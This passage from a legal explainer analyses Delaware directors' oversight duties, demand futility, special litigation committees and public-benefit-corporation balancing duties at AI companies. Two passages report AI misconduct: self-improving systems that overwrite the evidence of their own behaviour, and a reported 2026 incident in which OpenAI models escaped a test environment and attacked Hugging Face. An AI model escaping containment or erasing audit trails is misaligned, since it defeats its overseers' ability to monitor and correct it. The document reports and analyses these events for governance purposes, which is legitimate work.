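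A violation of these laws would not prove bad faith by itself. Stanford Law School treats a missing SB 53 report as one fact among several. It distinguishes a board that heard about the law and ignored it, which has a bad-faith problem, from one whose lawyers never mentioned it. But a board with no way of learning whether the company was complying might resemble Blue Bell's.

The shareholder must also show that the violation caused the company's loss. A $1 million fine means little to a company with billions in revenue, so a suit worth bringing would usually follow a disaster. If the company skipped a safeguard that its framework required and criminals exploited that gap, the connection is clear. If it filed an incident report late and a different model later caused harm, the late report would probably matter as little as the debris in Boeing's planes.

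### AI that improves AI

*The Ungovernable Machine*, published in March 2026, argues that some boards already face legal exposure over recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own ability to improve itself. The paper covers systems that make lasting changes to their own code, models or training, get better at making those changes with each round, and operate with little human review.

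Each round of changes to a self-improving AI system can overwrite the evidence of how it came to behave as it does. Without permanent logs, managers eventually have nothing to audit and so nothing to report to the board. When companies go without logs or human approval of changes, it is usually because monitoring is expensive or slow. Stanford Law School concludes that the resulting gap in oversight is deliberate, which makes bad faith easier to allege. SB 53 adds a legal duty for large developers because it covers risks from internal use, which includes experiments with self-improving systems even if the company never releases them.

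The weakest step in the argument is inferring bad faith from a decision to save money. Leaving out an expensive safeguard is a deliberate choice, but so are most budget decisions, and the court in the SolarWinds case treated how much effort to put into preventing hacks as a business decision. Bad faith requires directors to disregard a duty they know they have. SB 53 requires a framework and reports, but not permanent logs or human approval of each change. The AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, recommends documentation and monitoring, but it is voluntary. Managers also make most of these design choices, often without the board's knowledge.

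Stanford Law School concedes much of this, noting that no court has treated the safety of self-improving AI as mission critical and that poor governance alone is not bad faith. In its view, the claim would be strongest if someone had warned the directors that particular design choices would make the system impossible to monitor, and they had gone ahead without requiring controls. That would be a serious case, although the directors would still say they had knowingly taken a lawful risk. The outcome could depend on whether the same choices left the company unable to make the risk reports that SB 53 requires.

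Executives may be at greater risk of liability than directors. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers have a duty of oversight within their own areas. A chief technology officer who knew that a system was erasing its logs and deliberately kept this from the board could be liable, though the board would normally decide whether to sue.

No Delaware court appears to have ruled on an oversight claim over the safety of a frontier model, and as of March 2026 Stanford Law School knew of no suit over self-improving AI. The first Boeing case may be the nearest precedent, since software pushed down both planes that crashed. Eichenberger, Rotenberg and Sabatier, in *Artificial Intelligence*, conclude from it that a general risk committee and occasional updates from management may not be enough when AI safety is central to the business. However, Blue Bell and Boeing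 worked under detailed safety regulations, while the new state laws mostly require AI companies to write and follow their own rules.

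## Can directors who approved earlier releases judge a complaint about them?

Usually they can. Delaware courts don't disqualify directors from deciding whether the company should sue over a model's release merely because they voted for it. Accountants use the term "self-review" for people judging decisions they made or approved. Self-review is hard to avoid at an AI company, where the same board may approve several releases a year and then receive the complaints about them.

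### The argument for disqualifying them

The argument has three premises:

1. The directors approved the release.
2. A finding that the release was wrongful would cost them money or embarrass them.
3. People can't judge a question fairly when one of the answers would hurt them.

People who approved a decision plausibly do find it hard to judge a complaint about it fairly, and Delaware judges once came close to accepting that view. In a 1924 case, the Court of Chancery considered it settled that shareholders needn't make a demand on alleged wrongdoers, who would be "invited to sue themselves". In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), the Delaware Supreme Court explained that such cases had never meant that approving a decision makes a director hostile to any suit over it. The defendants also pointed out that a board can do more than sue or refuse to sue, and that theirs could have cancelled the contract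 the shareholder objected to. An AI company's board could likewise restrict a model it regretted releasing without suing anybody.

Prior approval also carried little weight in the 2021 case about Facebook's non-voting stock. The four outside directors in dispute had all voted for the plan, and two of them had negotiated it with Zuckerberg, but the Delaware Supreme Court still required the pension fund to demand that the board sue before suing on the company's behalf. Under the test the court adopted, judges look at "the decision regarding the litigation demand, rather than the decision being challenged", according to Hogan Lovells' *United Food & Com. Workers Union v. Zuckerberg*. An earlier vote matters only if it would distort the director's decision about whether the company should sue.

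Fear of having to pay damages could distort directors' judgment of a complaint about a release they approved, but an exculpation clause removes most of the risk of paying for directors who were merely careless. *Aronson*, decided before exculpation clauses existed, allowed for rare decisions so egregious on their face that the directors who approved them are likely to be liable. At a company with such a clause, an egregious release now helps a shareholder mainly as evidence that the directors acted in bad faith.

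Potter Anderson's *The Omnipresent Specter of the Duty of Good Faith* explains that a company can reimburse directors for judgments and legal expenses only if they acted in good faith, so directors found not to have done so may have to pay both themselves.

Embarrassment over an earlier decision seldom disqualifies a director from judging a complaint about it. The current test covers material benefits, liability and ties to other people, and embarrassment doesn't fit easily under any of these. Nearly every suit over a board decision threatens to embarrass the directors who made it, so disqualifying them for that reason would bring back the rule that *Aronson* rejected. Delaware judges also tend to treat a director's reputation as a reason for trust. In the Martha Stewart case, they required facts suggesting that a director would risk that reputation for a friend.

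A shareholder might have a stronger objection to a director who personally vouched for the model and earns $1 million a year advising governments on AI safety. A finding that the release was reckless could end that income, so the director would have a financial interest in the outcome. The shareholder would still need specific facts about the director's clients and earnings.

In a footnote, the *Aronson* court acknowledged that critics would accuse it of ignoring "structural bias", the tendency of directors who work together to go easy on one another. It answered that shareholders could plead specific facts about bias on a particular board. This isn't much help, because reluctance to admit a mistake rarely leaves a record. The problem may also be worse for safety decisions than for most others. Each release becomes a precedent for the next, so directors who concede that one release was reckless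 also cast doubt on later ones.

The rule is still defensible because, if approving a release disqualified directors from judging complaints about it, control of the company's claim would pass to whichever shareholder sued. That shareholder might own a single share, and their lawyers would be working for a fee.

### What does disqualify them

A director who votes for a release knowing that the company is breaking the law to make it has probably acted in bad faith. Exculpation doesn't cover that, so the director faces a serious risk of liability and can't judge a demand about the release.

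Knowing neglect can have the same effect without any illegality, though it is harder to plead. Disney's shareholders sued over the hiring of the company's president, Michael Ovitz, who left after little more than a year with a payout of more than $100 million. They alleged that the directors had left the terms to the chief executive, Ovitz's friend, and had asked almost nothing about them. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that these facts, if true, were enough to excuse demand. The directors later won at trial. A shareholder could make a similar case against directors who knew they should see a model's test results and voted without asking for them.

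A material personal benefit also disqualifies a director. *Aronson* cites a 1982 case in which five of the nine directors of Texas International had approved a stock plan that was likely to benefit them, and the court excused demand. Suppose each outside director of an AI company holds a $3 million stock award that pays out only if the next model ships by December. Those directors gain from an early release in a way ordinary shareholders don't. The award could disqualify them from judging a complaint that the company launched too soon, even if their votes were careful and lawful.

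A director who has publicly called critics of the release hysterical can still count as able to consider a shareholder's demand, because the test for excusing demand doesn't cover directors' opinions. Prejudgment matters more if the board then refuses the demand without investigating it, because the shareholder can argue that the refusal was wrongful. It matters most when the director joins a special litigation committee, whose members have to prove that they are impartial.

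### A board of eight, counted three times

Suppose an AI company has eight directors: the chief executive, five outside directors who approved the last release, and two newcomers who joined after it. None of the outside directors has close ties to the chief executive. Criminals misuse the model, the company pays $900 million in settlements, and a shareholder wants the people responsible to repay the company. *Delaware Supreme Court Announces New Demand Futility Test* (Savitt, McLeod and Reddy, 2021) describes the threshold the shareholder must meet, which is to disqualify at least half of the current directors, or four of the eight.

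| What the complaint shows | Chief executive | The five who approved | Newcomers | Unable to judge | Must the shareholder make a demand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five approved the release after a short briefing | Unable | Able | Able | 1 of 8 | Yes |
| Minutes show that the five knew the company had skipped a legally required test | Unable | Unable | Able | 6 of 8 | No |
| The same minutes, but newcomers replaced two of the five before the suit | Unable | Three remain, all unable | Four, all able | 4 of 8 | No |

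Under the first count, the chief executive could owe damages as an officer for recommending the launch after barely looking at the test results. The five directors may have been just as careless, but the charter protects them from damages for carelessness. The shareholder therefore still needs three more directors who cannot judge the complaint impartially.

In the second count, the company had published a safety framework that promised a particular test before every release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. According to the minutes, the general counsel told the directors that staff had skipped the test and that launching would break the law. The five voted for the launch anyway, and criminals then used the capability that the test would have detected. This evidence disqualifies all five.

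If the minutes showed that the general counsel had wrongly advised the board that the framework allowed exceptions, the five directors could say they relied on that advice in good faith. The count would probably fall back to one, even though the company had broken the same law and caused the same loss.

In the third count, two of the five have left the board. The shareholder can still sue them, but they would not be considering a demand, so they are left out of the tally. Four of the eight current directors remain unable to judge it, and exactly half is enough. If one of those four left, the remaining three would be too few. The company could also defeat the count by adding a ninth seat before the suit and filling it with another independent newcomer, because four of nine is less than half.

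### When the board changes during the suit

The relevant board is normally the one in office when the shareholder first files. *Braddock v. Zimmerman* (Holland, 2006), a case about the travel website Priceline, decided which board is relevant if the shareholder amends the complaint after new directors have joined.

A shareholder, Mark Zimmerman, accused several Priceline directors of insider trading in November 2000, when the board had eleven members. The Court of Chancery dismissed an amended complaint in December 2002 because Zimmerman had neither made a demand on the board nor shown that one would be futile. When he filed another version in April 2003, the board had thirteen members, seven of them new. For one of the claims, the Court of Chancery judged futility based on the old board. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling and required the court to consider the new board instead.

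A shareholder who amends a complaint can rely on the old board only for claims that are already "validly in litigation". That takes three things:

- the original complaint was properly pleaded as a derivative suit
- it satisfied the test for excusing demand
- the amendment challenges essentially the same act or transaction

A dismissed complaint can't meet these conditions, even if the judge allowed the shareholder to try again. Dismissal means the complaint either was badly pleaded or failed to excuse demand.

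If the original complaint does meet them, the shareholder doesn't have to stop and make a demand when impartial directors arrive. Holland reasoned that a new board has other ways to protect the company. It can take over the suit as plaintiff, ask the court to end it, let the shareholder carry on, or appoint a special litigation committee.

This makes it risky to file a complaint early with little evidence. Suppose the shareholder in the example sues based on newspaper reports, without the damaging minutes. The court dismisses the complaint ten months later, by which time three of the five directors have retired and been replaced. The shareholder then obtains the minutes, but they now disqualify only three of the eight directors, the chief executive and two others. If the original complaint had included the minutes, the count would have stayed at six. Waiting for the records is also risky,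 since directors can retire while a company resists a section 220 request.

A shareholder who sues over one model and later adds a complaint about another should expect to argue demand futility for both boards if the board has changed in between. JD Supra's *Chancery Dismisses Fiduciary Duty Action Alleging Brophy and Caremark Claims* describes plaintiffs who sued directors for insider trading and added an oversight claim after the board had changed. They could have argued futility for the old board on the insider-trading claim, but they argued it only for the new board, and the court dismissed the suit.

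Which board the court assesses can decide the case. Potter Anderson's *In re Affiliated Computer Services, Inc. S'holders Litig* describes a 2009 decision in which the new board was wholly independent, so the plaintiffs could avoid dismissal only by showing that the court should assess the old board instead.

### Committees that can end a suit

A board may still keep control of a claim when too many of its directors are conflicted for the full board to judge it. In the second head count above, six directors are conflicted, but the board can appoint the two newcomers as a committee with the power to investigate the suit and ask the court to dismiss it. Delaware law allows such a committee to have as few as one member.

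The leading case is *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* (1981). A shareholder, William Maldonado, sued Zapata's directors in 1975 without making a demand, on the ground that all of them had taken part in the alleged misconduct. According to Quimbee's *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado*, the company then added two outside directors and made them an investigation committee, which concluded that ending the suit was in Zapata's interest. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to give that conclusion the protection of the business judgment rule. It set up a review in two steps:

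1. The court checks that the committee was independent, investigated in good faith and had reasonable grounds for its conclusions.
2. If so, the court may use its own business judgment to decide whether ending the suit would serve the company.

*Directors' Business Judgment in Terminating Derivative Suits Subject to Judicial Review*, a law-review note on the case, describes the court's use of its own judgment as mandatory, but later decisions made it optional. Chandler (2010) explains in *London v. Tyrrell* that this step is meant for cases in which a committee meets the formal requirements but the result seems contrary to their spirit.

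Unlike directors at the demand stage, the committee is not presumed independent. It must show that there is no real factual dispute about its independence, good faith and investigation, and the shareholder can demand documents and question its members under oath. If a real dispute remains on any of these points, the suit continues under the shareholder's control. Chandler observed that, on identical facts, the same director could be found independent at the demand stage but not on a committee.

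Shareholders get the closer scrutiny of *Zapata* only if the board was conflicted and the law excused them from making a demand. In *Busch v. Richardson*, the Delaware Court of Chancery declined to apply *Zapata* where a shareholder had made a demand.

### Three committees that failed

Two Stanford professors failed to prove their independence in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003), even though they had joined Oracle's board after the stock sales they investigated. They had tenure and no fundraising duties, and nobody questioned their good faith, but Strine required them to dispel any real doubt about their independence. One defendant had taught one of the professors as a doctoral student, and another had given Stanford $15.8 million, personally and through a foundation. To find against these defendants, the professors would have had to recommend that Oracle sue both for insider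 trading.

*London v. Tyrrell* involved iGov, a government contractor. In January 2007 its three directors, including Michael Tyrrell, approved a plan that gave them 60% of 300,000 new stock options. They priced the options at $4.92 a share. A valuation the plaintiffs commissioned put the stock's value one month earlier at $15.45 a share. Two directors who joined that August, Vincent Salvatori and John Vinter, later became the special litigation committee. Neither had voted for the plan or received anything under it, but both had joined at Tyrrell's invitation. Vinter's wife was Tyrrell's cousin. Salvatori had once employed Tyrrell and credited him with helping to get a good price for Salvatori's old company.

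The judge, Chandler, also considered whether the two had prejudged the suit. They sat on an audit committee that had reviewed the plaintiffs' valuations a year before the special committee existed. Chandler wrote that knowing about a suit beforehand may not be enough to raise doubts about a committee member, but that doubts do arise if the evidence suggests the members had already rejected the claims and then investigated to discredit them. Salvatori had testified that the committee "attacked it all", and Vinter's notes had the heading "McLean attack", referring to the firm that did the valuations. This evidence reinforced doubts that the ties to Tyrrell had already raised. The reasoning suggests that prejudgment alone could defeat a committee, but it would be risky to cite the decision as proof.

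A director of an AI company who attended an earlier briefing on a safety complaint could therefore probably serve on a committee reviewing it, but probably not if the director had emailed colleagues that the complaint was nonsense and that the company needed a report to prove it.

Under *London*, a committee must also look into every theory in the complaint, check the defendants' account of disputed facts against independent sources, and get the law right. A committee that reviewed a model release by interviewing the chief executive but not the testers who objected would have trouble meeting this standard.

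The latest of the three cases concerns Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that listed its shares in April 2021. Insiders sold about $2.9 billion of stock at the listing, and the price fell sharply after the company announced disappointing results a month later. A shareholder, Adam Grabski, sued the sellers on Coinbase's behalf. Eight days after the court refused to dismiss the suit, the board appointed a committee of two directors, Kelly Kramer and Gokul Rajaram. In a ten-month investigation, they collected about 60,000 documents, interviewed 21 witnesses and concluded in a 332-page report that the suit had no merit.

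On January 30, 2026, McCormick (2026), in *Grabski v. Andreessen*, refused to end the suit. The trouble was Rajaram's history with Marc Andreessen, a defendant whose venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had sold $118.7 million of Coinbase stock:

- Andreessen had invested in Rajaram's startup in 2007 and advised it, and was on Facebook's board when Facebook bought it. The sale roughly doubled Rajaram's wealth.
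- Rajaram's investment firm had put money into about 50 funding rounds alongside Andreessen Horowitz.
- Rajaram and Andreessen Horowitz's staff exchanged hundreds of emails during the investigation, including dozens of referrals, and the staff called Rajaram their "MVP".

The committee replied that Rajaram was worth about $400 million and could easily do without the relationship, and Rajaram testified that he would be willing to sue Andreessen without hesitation. McCormick accepted Rajaram's good faith but held that the ties, taken together, created too great a risk of bias. On a two-member committee, doubt about one member's independence is enough to defeat the committee's request. The committee's law firm, Wilson Sonsini, had worked for Andreessen Horowitz on at least ten financing rounds during the investigation. McCormick called this "suboptimal" but did not rule on it.

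The decision also limits a remark in the Oracle case that hardly anyone in Palo Alto could accuse Larry Ellison, Oracle's founder, of insider trading without some fear of social awkwardness. McCormick called the remark a fair observation but not a legal rule, because Delaware courts do not disqualify directors for that fear.

Kramer and Rajaram were both on Coinbase's board at the time of the listing, and according to their report the board had preferred that way of going public. Grabski didn't challenge Kramer's independence, and McCormick's objection to Rajaram didn't concern his being a director then. So even a special litigation committee can include people who were on the board when the disputed events happened. But Kramer and Rajaram were judging other people's stock sales, not their own votes. A committee member whose own vote for a release was being challenged would find it much harder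 to prove impartiality.

Some committees succeed in ending a suit. A shareholder of the restaurant chain El Pollo Loco sued over insiders' stock sales, and a committee investigated and asked the court to end the suit. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2022, according to Justia's summary. By then every defendant except a private investment firm had settled. A committee that fails to end a suit can still help the defendants. After the Oracle committee failed, the remaining defendants won without a trial, on reasoning that largely followed the committee's report. McCormick thought the Coinbase committee might also help the defendants in its case.

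### Why boards turn to new directors

Boards usually address self-review by adding new directors, who have no earlier vote to defend. A court is unlikely to hold them liable for something that happened before they joined. At the demand stage, they also raise the proportion of directors who took no part in the decision. The committees in *Zapata*, Oracle and *London* all consisted of directors who had joined after the events in dispute.

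The weakness of appointing new directors is that the existing directors usually choose them and tend to ask people they know. At iGov, a defendant recruited both committee members, and the one married to a defendant's cousin was an especially poor choice. An AI company that wants a credible committee should probably have a search firm find candidates and check their investments, past jobs and friendships before they join. That will be difficult because many qualified people have worked at, funded or advised the same few companies.

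If an AI company adds two directors a month after a disaster, they are still presumed independent at the demand stage, as other directors are. A shareholder can't overcome that presumption just by pointing to the date and saying the company packed the board. The new directors count as able to judge the complaint unless it describes a real tie or a stake of their own.

### The stricter rule for auditors

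Auditors work under a much stricter rule. The international ethics code for accountants lists self-review as a threat to independence, separate from others such as self-interest and familiarity. In the United States, the SEC considers whether a service would leave auditors auditing their own work. Its rules generally bar an accounting firm from keeping a client's books or valuing its assets and then auditing the results, whether or not the firm was careless or stood to lose anything.

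The auditors' rule, if applied to the board of eight, would disqualify the five directors in the first count, where the shareholder can show only that they approved the release. Including the chief executive, six would be disqualified.

One reason for the difference is that a company can hire another accounting firm but can't easily replace its board. Directors also have to make decisions and deal with the consequences, which is impossible without some self-review. Auditors sell an opinion that outsiders can trust, so even the appearance of bias does damage. Their rule isn't absolute either, since the same firm can audit a company for decades and so revisit its own past opinions. In the United States, though, the lead audit partner must step aside after five years.

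A company can voluntarily adopt something closer to the auditors' rule. Its board could send every serious complaint about a released model to directors who joined after the release, or to an outside reviewer. This would cost little compared with a lawsuit, and it would also help with complaints that never reach a court, such as an employee's warning that a model already on sale is more dangerous than the tests suggested. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt releases, may well receive such warnings about models it chose not to halt.

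### What experienced directors know

Companies can reply that the directors who approved earlier releases know the most about the risks. They have read years of test reports, seen which warnings came true and learned which managers understate problems. A newcomer who has never seen a biological-weapons evaluation may depend on management to explain one, and management has reasons to defend the release.

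Experience with earlier releases is a strong reason to let directors decide on the next one. A board that excluded everyone who had approved a previous model would lose that experience every few months, and Delaware law does not require it to exclude them. Directors can also become more cautious if an earlier release went badly.

The argument is much weaker for a complaint about a past release. A shareholder's claim against directors mostly depends on what they knew, what the law required and whether they tried to do their jobs. A retired judge can read the minutes and answer those questions without knowing how to build a language model. The experienced directors can still serve as witnesses, and a committee can hire experts for the technical parts. The iGov committee had faults, but it commissioned its own valuation and withheld the earlier ones from the firm that prepared it. A committee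 investigating a model release could similarly have an outside laboratory repeat the disputed tests before showing that laboratory the company's results.

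## What directors of a public benefit corporation owe, and to whom

Directors of public benefit corporations (PBCs) such as Anthropic and OpenAI Group owe the same duties as other Delaware directors, plus the balancing duty in section 365 of the Delaware Code. That section also makes the balancing duty very hard to enforce.

### Three interests to balance

Section 365(a) requires the board to run the company in a way that balances:

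- the shareholders' financial interests
- the best interests of the people the company's conduct materially affects
- the specific public benefit that the company's charter names

In an ordinary corporation, directors can help employees, customers or the public only as a way to make the company more valuable to its shareholders over the long run. That still gives a careful board plenty of room to act, because a disaster would hurt shareholders too. But directors run into legal trouble when they admit they are giving up profit for the public's sake. In 2010 the Court of Chancery struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist, the classified-ads site, after its controllers argued that the defence protected the site's public-service culture. Directors of a public benefit corporation can make this trade-off openly, for example by writing in the minutes that a six-month delay will cost $1 billion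 and that they are choosing it to protect people outside the company.

The public benefit can conflict with the interests of the people affected. Suppose a company's charter commits it to curing disease, and its new model is excellent at both designing drugs and breaking into hospital computers. Releasing the model early would serve the stated benefit, but delaying it would be safer for the hospitals' patients. Section 365 doesn't rank the three interests or set their weights, so a board that carefully considers the patients and then releases the model has probably complied.

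### Who can hold directors to it

The patients can't legally require the directors to balance these interests. Under section 365(b), a company's public purpose doesn't give its directors "any duty to any person" because of that person's interest in the public benefit, or "on account of any interest materially affected by the corporation's conduct". The patients could still sue the company for their own injuries, since the clause rules out only duties that come from the public-benefit provisions.

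Directors owe the balancing duty to the company and its shareholders, and only shareholders who meet section 367's ownership threshold can sue to enforce it. At a listed company, the patients would therefore depend on investors who together held about $2 million of stock and were willing to sue over hospital security.

Those investors would then have to overcome the safe harbour for directors in the rest of section 365(b). Under it, a director satisfies their fiduciary duties on a balancing decision if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes this as a business judgment rule written into the statute.

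The safe harbour protects decisions, so it shouldn't help a board that never discussed a model's dangers. Shareholders could still bring an oversight claim against that board. Because the clause doesn't mention good faith, directors who knowingly let the company skip a legally required test might argue that they were informed, had no personal stake and were balancing the three interests. A court would almost certainly reject this, because a duty to balance interests doesn't entitle a board to break the law.

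### Stock ownership and failures to balance

Under section 365(c), owning company stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision unless it would do so at an ordinary corporation. Without this rule, any director with a lot of stock would have a conflict between their own financial interest and the public's, and hardly any decision at a founder-run company would count as disinterested. An award that pays out only if a model ships by a set date would still create a conflict. But the most obvious reason a director might favour a launch, that it could raise the value of their stock, generally does not count as a conflict under the rule.

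Section 365(c) also protects directors who fail to balance the interests but have no conflict of interest. Their failure doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty when a court applies an exculpation clause or decides whether the company may reimburse their legal costs. At a company with the usual exculpation clause, they therefore owe no damages for the failure and can normally decide how the company responds to a shareholder's demand that it sue over it.

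A company can change this default in its charter. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) advises PBCs to check whether their charters do.

### The student lender's rescue

Delaware created the PBC in 2013, but its courts said almost nothing about what PBC directors owe until July 29, 2026. That day, in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Cook (2026) dismissed a suit against directors of MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students.

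Under its loan agreements, MPower had to hold at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, and it was going to fall short. Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, already held nearly $109 million of its debt and 25.5% of its common stock. One day before the deadline, they offered $20 million if they could convert their debt into stock at $2.04 a share. MPower's previous funding round, in 2021, had valued the stock at $15.50. The conversion price later rose to $2.25, but conversion would still give the two firms about 85% of the company.

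The board approved the offer on a non-exclusive basis, without the votes of Tilden Park's two designees, and appointed a committee of three directors to consider it. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, and told the adviser to look for a deal that diluted the other shareholders less. The company's lawyer and its chief executive both recommended a shareholder vote, and holders of more than half the stock asked for one. The committee approved the deal on March 28 without a vote.

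Shareholders with nearly 30% of the stock sued the three committee members for breach of duty and the two firms for aiding and abetting it. They argued that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better deal. At an ordinary corporation, they would have relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 case that requires directors who sell control to seek the best price reasonably available. Judges review such a sale with "enhanced scrutiny", which means they decide whether the directors acted reasonably.

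Cook separated the duty *Revlon* places on directors from how closely courts review their decisions. The duty to get the highest price can't apply to a PBC because section 365(a) requires directors to balance price against other interests. Closer review might still apply, since a sale of control tempts directors in the same ways at a PBC as at an ordinary corporation. Cook called this possible test "PBC" enhanced scrutiny and suggested that courts might ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness.

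The judge didn't have to decide whether the test exists, because the safe harbour ended the case. The shareholders had to plead facts showing that it didn't apply. They conceded that the committee members were disinterested and independent, and that they had no facts showing gross negligence. In their complaint, they challenged only the search for a better price and didn't mention students or MPower's public purpose. Their lawyers waited until a later brief to argue that the committee had done no balancing, which was too late, and the shareholders had never used section 220 to ask for the company's records. Cook treated the requirement of sound judgment as a ban on waste, which means giving something away for literally nothing, and MPower had received money it urgently needed.

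The claim against Tilden Park and King Street also failed. Section 365(b) treats the directors' duties as satisfied, so there was no breach for the firms to have helped with. An exculpation clause alone would not have protected them, because it only spares directors from paying damages, and outsiders who helped directors breach their duties can still be liable.

Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that disinterested, informed boards should have significant protection. That conclusion is fair, but the case was unusually easy for the defendants. Gibson Dunn warns against reading too much into the ruling because the complaint conceded so much, and notes that the court didn't consider whether the two firms owed duties of their own as controllers.

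The *Revlon* half of the decision matters to an AI company mainly if someone tries to buy the company. Suppose one bidder offers $90 billion and plans to disband the safety team, and another offers $80 billion and promises to keep it. An ordinary board that had decided to sell would generally have to take the $90 billion, but a PBC's board could choose either offer. Morrison Foerster reports that some lawyers call this a "sweet pill", after the poison pills that companies use to block takeovers.

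### What counts as informed

Under enhanced scrutiny, Cook wrote, shareholders would have to plead that directors failed to inform themselves "as to the three interests", wording that could matter a good deal for model releases. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* reads this as requiring a failure on all three. Morrison Foerster points out that a director could then win by showing attention to any one of them.

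On that reading, a board that studied the revenue forecast for a new model but never looked at the safety tests would count as informed. This can't be what the legislature wanted from a duty to balance. The judge also didn't need to go that far, because the MPower shareholders had pleaded nothing about two of the interests. A better reading is that ignoring any one interest can make a decision uninformed. No court has yet chosen between the two readings.

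Either way, the boards' lawyers will want minutes that mention all three. That may encourage real discussion, or the same standard paragraph may appear in the minutes of every meeting. To tell which happened, a shareholder who gets the minutes would have to look at what the directors asked and what management gave them.

### Too late and too soon

A hypothetical listed PBC has seven directors and a model that is ready in March. Testers find that it can help plan attacks on power grids, and the safety staff want until September to fix this. The directors read the test report, question the safety staff and the head of sales, and discuss the decision at two meetings.

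Suppose the board decides not to launch a model in March. A rival launches in April, the company loses $3 billion in sales, and a shareholder sues because the board delayed too long. If the board does launch in March and criminals use the model to black out a city, a different shareholder sues because the board sacrificed the company's public purpose.

The safe harbour protects the board whether it waits or launches. The directors were informed. Most of them own stock that would gain from a launch, but that is not a conflict under section 365(c). People of sound judgment could disagree about waiting six months. Neither choice violates the ban on waste, since waiting gives the company a safer product and launching gives it revenue.

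The two complaints come apart when a director has a personal stake beyond ordinary stock.

| What the shareholder can show | Complaint that the board waited too long | Complaint that the board launched too soon |
|---|---|---|
| The directors own a lot of company stock | Protected | Protected |
| Two directors have most of their wealth in the rival | Those two lose the protection | Protected, because a launch would not help the rival |
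| Five outside directors hold awards that pay only if the model ships by June | Protected, because they acted against their own interest | Those five lose the protection |
| The board never asked for the test results | Probably unprotected, but the usual charter clause bars damages | The same |

The safe harbour applies to each director separately, so one director's conflict doesn't expose the others. A conflicted director also loses the protection of section 365(c) and can be liable for disloyalty, though the shareholder would still have to prove disloyalty. The June awards would especially damage the defence because they give five of the seven directors a stake in the launch, so the shareholder could also sue without making a demand on the board.

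A challenge to a PBC board's decision depends mostly on whether the directors were disinterested, because almost any decision passes the waste test and a director who was merely uninformed owes no damages if the charter has the usual exculpation clause. A shareholder with limited time should probably examine the directors' pay agreements and outside investments before the model's test results. For the same reason, a PBC that wants its release decisions to stand up in court should never tie directors' pay to a launch date.

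### A charter that forbids balancing

A company can bind its directors more tightly than section 365 does. After negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI Group adopted a charter clause that requires its directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide safety and security issues. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. Delaware also aimed to keep investors' interests from diluting the mission, according to its Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

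Because the charter clause forbids OpenAI Group's directors to consider lost sales, a shareholder who says the company waited too long on safety grounds has almost nothing to argue. The clause also gives a shareholder who says it launched too soon a better case than they would have at an ordinary PBC.

OpenAI Group's charter bars directors from considering shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety questions. If the minutes of a release meeting recorded a director saying, "We have to launch before the share sale," the remark would be evidence that the director broke the charter. A judge could find that breach without deciding how dangerous the model was or how much weight the danger deserved. At a PBC without such a clause, the remark would be lawful, since directors are supposed to consider shareholders' financial interests.

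The directors may also lose some of their protection. Section 365(b) covers decisions that involve the balancing duty, which arguably leaves out decisions where directors aren't allowed to balance. The business judgment rule would still apply, but it doesn't protect directors who knowingly violate the company's charter. Section 365(c) wouldn't protect them either, because it excuses only failures to balance.

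Breaching the command is therefore easier to prove than bad balancing if the shareholder has evidence of the directors' reasons, but usually there won't be any. A board that has had legal advice will not mention the share sale in its minutes, and the mission is broad enough to cover most commercial motives. A director can sincerely say that revenue pays for safety research, or that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals.

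The company can also dispute whether a decision was about safety. *Not For Private Gain* (2026), the latest report from a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, says OpenAI has not publicly explained what "safety and security" covers. A decision to drop a slow and expensive monitoring tool might be a safety issue, an engineering issue or both. The campaign's earlier *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) regretted that the clause doesn't expressly cover other decisions in which profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying. It also urged the attorneys general to require records written at the time showing that OpenAI's safety committee had considered only the mission.

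The events of summer 2026 show how much a plaintiff would need those records. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that it didn't have to be stopped. On July 7, three days after the models crashed an internal server, the company resumed its cyber tests. These look like serious mistakes, but the clause binds directors, and the public record doesn't show that any director made those choices, or why they were made. The board probably would have broken the rule against considering money if it had approved the restart to keep a launch on schedule, but nobody broke that rule if staff continued the tests because they underestimated the models.

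There is also some doubt about whether the clause is valid. Section 141(a) allows a charter to change how a board exercises its powers, and the California Attorney General treats the clause as consistent with it. But under section 365(a), a PBC's board "shall" balance three interests, with no exception for charters, whereas section 365(c) expressly lets a charter change its rule on exculpation. An investor angry about a delay could argue that OpenAI Group's charter can't remove a duty the statute imposes. The company would answer that the mission is its stated public benefit, and that the charter only settles in advance which interest prevails on safety. A judge would probably be reluctant to strike down a clause that two states relied on and that later investors could read before buying, but no court seems to have considered the question.

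The mission-only clause is binding because it is in the company's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI has also promised, in a separate document called the OpenAI Charter, to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The agreement with California requires the company to publish that document. But Not For Private Gain points out that the promise isn't in the certificate, so it doesn't legally bind OpenAI Group's directors as the clause does.

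### A shield or a permission

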